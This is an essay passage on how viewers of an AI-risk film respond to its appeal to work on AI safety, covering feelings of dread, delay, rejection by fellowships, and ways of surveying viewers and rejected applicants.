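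None of these figures shows how many people would consider working on AI risk, or how they would feel if someone suggested it. A pollster could find out with three questions:

- Is there anything you could do yourself that would make an AI catastrophe less likely?
- Could people like you make one less likely by acting together?
- If an organisation asked you to consider working on the problem full time, would you feel more able to help, less able, or no different?

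Answers to the third question would be guesses, because people are bad at predicting how they will feel. But if answers to the first two differed widely, campaigners would know whether to focus on self-efficacy or collective efficacy.

### Two viewers of the film

Some viewers gave personal accounts after 80,000 Hours staff announced the film's launch on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and asked for feedback. One liked the film but thought such stories often sensationalise the issue without offering good practical steps, and described feeling "some dread such as 'oh gosh, there's nothing I can do'".

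This viewer had noticed the careers resources at the end, so the career appeal did not remove the dread for at least one person. The appeal may not have caused the dread either, since the film is frightening enough by itself, and the viewer might have felt worse if Floyd had made no request.

The comment is also awkward evidence for critics of career appeals, because the viewer wanted more career advice. The viewer suggested that later videos include advice on how to work on AI, which they thought would relieve the gloom. They saw the obstacle as time rather than skill, since many people on YouTube are young and college students may not graduate until after 2027. A student who believes the film's dates could conclude that she will be too late, even if she is bright, technical and free to move to San Francisco.

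Another viewer in the same discussion had been avoiding anything about *AI 2027* to protect their mental health. They found the film very approachable and said that Floyd's manner and the video's style helped them get through the dark parts. They didn't mention the careers links.

Dread and avoidance are both understandable reactions to a story in which everyone may die, and neither comment justifies guessing at the writer's health. One viewer came away feeling helpless, while another expected the film to be hard to bear but didn't find it so. The two comments don't show which reaction is more common. Both writers were also using a forum where most people already know 80,000 Hours, and they were replying to a post that asked for criticism.

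Stone's focus groups are a better guide to how people outside the movement talk, though nobody had asked the participants to change careers. Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, said, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Stephen, a retired man in the West Midlands, thought ordinary people have power collectively but that "the 1% control the 99%". Neither was talking about AI safety jobs, but if Diane heard that a community of determined people was working on the problem, with fellowships in Berkeley and London, she might well see that community as "up there" too.

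### People who tried to help

The belief that only experts can help may keep people studying for a long time. In a post on an AI alignment research forum, NicholasKees regrets having spent "so many years of my life just upskilling" because of that belief, and now tells readers that there are no experts and no time to become one. The post is addressed to people who feel overwhelmed by the danger and don't know where to start. NicholasKees promises to help anyone who gets in touch and has a long list of projects that need doing.

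NicholasKees describes delay rather than rejection, and doesn't mention applying for anything or hearing a career appeal, so the belief behind the delay may have come from elsewhere. The years may not have been wasted, since they may be why NicholasKees can now hand out projects to other people. But the account shows how someone can be willing to help, and able to study for years, without starting. An appeal that tells most beginners to expect one to three years of preparation could delay a cautious person in the same way. Todd's advice to apply widely and see what comes back discourages such delay, but it also exposes people to rejection much sooner.

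A non-technical reader who believes that only experts matter can either retrain or give up. NicholasKees retrained, but people who give up have little reason to post about it on a forum for alignment researchers.

People who get into the field sometimes describe it as a relief. Todd is the most prominent example, although he helped to build the field's main careers charity rather than switching into an existing job. In the interview summarised by Qureshi, he calls the situation frightening and says that pure excitement about AI seems "very off base". He doesn't find it helpful to dwell on the fear, and tries to concentrate on what he can change. He sometimes feels grateful to play any part in such an important period of history. Qureshi, who also works for the charity, says she finds it encouraging and motivating that people can move into useful roles fairly quickly. She and Todd have good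 reason to believe this, but they are also paid to tell other people about it.

An academic who commented on the film's launch post gave a less happy account. Working with OpenAI researchers on a report about trustworthy AI had led the academic to trust the company more, but many of the safety-minded people there later left. After speaking to some of them, the academic had the impression that they felt the company had used them as "useful idiots". The academic suspected that 80,000 Hours had steered many of them towards the company.

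That account is second-hand, and the academic was arguing that the charity should stop putting jobs at AI companies at the top of its list. But it describes an outcome that placement figures would miss. A person who hears an appeal, retrains and gets hired counts as a success for the charity, even if she later decides that her work made a dangerous company look responsible. A survey of people who have switched would need to cover both whether they found a job in AI safety and whether they found purpose in it.

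People who help without changing jobs usually have less to tell. Under the launch post, a member of an AI safety group in Berlin offered to help with a German version of the channel. They had found a small, specific way to help, but didn't say whether it made them feel better. About 30,000 people have written to lawmakers through ControlAI's tool, and the records of their messages don't show how they felt either. If sending a message mostly leaves people feeling that they have done their bit, it would do for the administrator what Todd's work does for him, with far less effort. If it mostly feels futile, Wiblin's advice has a problem that counting messages can't reveal. ControlAI could find out by emailing its supporters a short questionnaire, though those who had lost interest would be the least likely to answer.

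### Trying and being turned away

Todd feels less stressed because he is doing his part. Someone who tries to enter the field and fails might feel the same relief, depending on what causes it.

If the relief comes from effort, a rejected applicant may be entitled to it too. Suppose the administrator reads for three months, applies for twelve operations jobs and gets none. She has done her best, and she may return to her hospital thinking that other people are handling the problem and that she at least offered to help. But if the relief comes from having a role, she has lost it. She may even be worse off than before the film, because twelve rejections seem to confirm her earlier assumption that she couldn't help.

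Todd's remark describes someone who has "figured out what I can do", whereas an applicant who has just been rejected has only ruled out one option, at least for now. She might regain the feeling of knowing what she can do by donating or volunteering. This would be easier if someone had mentioned those options before she applied, so that they didn't seem second best.

Being rejected is a different harm from being discouraged by the request, and it affects different people. The request takes a minute to hear and could affect hundreds of thousands of viewers, most of whom will never apply for anything. Far fewer people apply and are rejected, even though selective fellowships turn away about 95% of applicants. But each of them may have spent months of evenings and some savings on the attempt, with high hopes. The care worker is at risk only from hearing the request, while the administrator is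 at risk from both because she is qualified enough to try.

80,000 Hours could protect the care worker by changing the film's last few minutes. It could protect the administrator without changing the film, by putting Todd's warning about competition on the page where she decides to apply. Employers could also help protect her by telling rejected candidates how close they came. A blunter warning in the film would help the administrator but might convince the care worker that the field has no use for anyone like him.

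It is hard to say how much of a rejected applicant's unhappiness is due to the appeal. The employer made the decision, and some applicants would have found the field without any film. But an organisation that encourages people to enter a crowded competition has some responsibility for what happens to those who are rejected. A training programme that ranks its applicants could measure the effect of its own decisions by surveying the people just above and just below the cutoff a year later. The two groups would be almost equally able, so differences in their mood, work and willingness to help in other ways would mostly be due to the decision. The comparison would not show whether rejected applicants were worse off than if they had never applied.

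AI safety talent programmes don't seem to follow up with the applicants they reject. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum audited 17 of them and found that none had published such a follow-up. The programmes that mention their counterfactual effect estimate it by asking the people they accepted.

### Viewers who wrote nothing

People who had a strong reaction are more likely to describe it, and people who found a role in the field have more places to do so. Someone who gave up after a year of applications may not want to write about it on a forum that potential employers read. A viewer who thought the film was silly and closed the tab has little reason to write about it.

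Such viewers may well be the majority, so the comments are almost useless for estimating proportions. A single remark about dread could appear among a few dozen comments whether one viewer in a hundred felt that way or one in two. Nor is silence evidence of indifference, since someone trying not to think about the film would also leave no comment.

An ordinary poll wouldn't find these people either. Suppose two million American adults have watched at least part of the film, which is a guess, out of about 265 million. A national poll of 2,000 adults would include about 15 of them:

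2,000 × (2 ÷ 265) ≈ 15

A pollster would have to screen about 53,000 people to find 400 viewers. The pollster would also need to ask when each viewer stopped watching, since most views ended before Floyd's request. An experiment with people who hadn't seen the film would be cheaper, and would include those who were bored.
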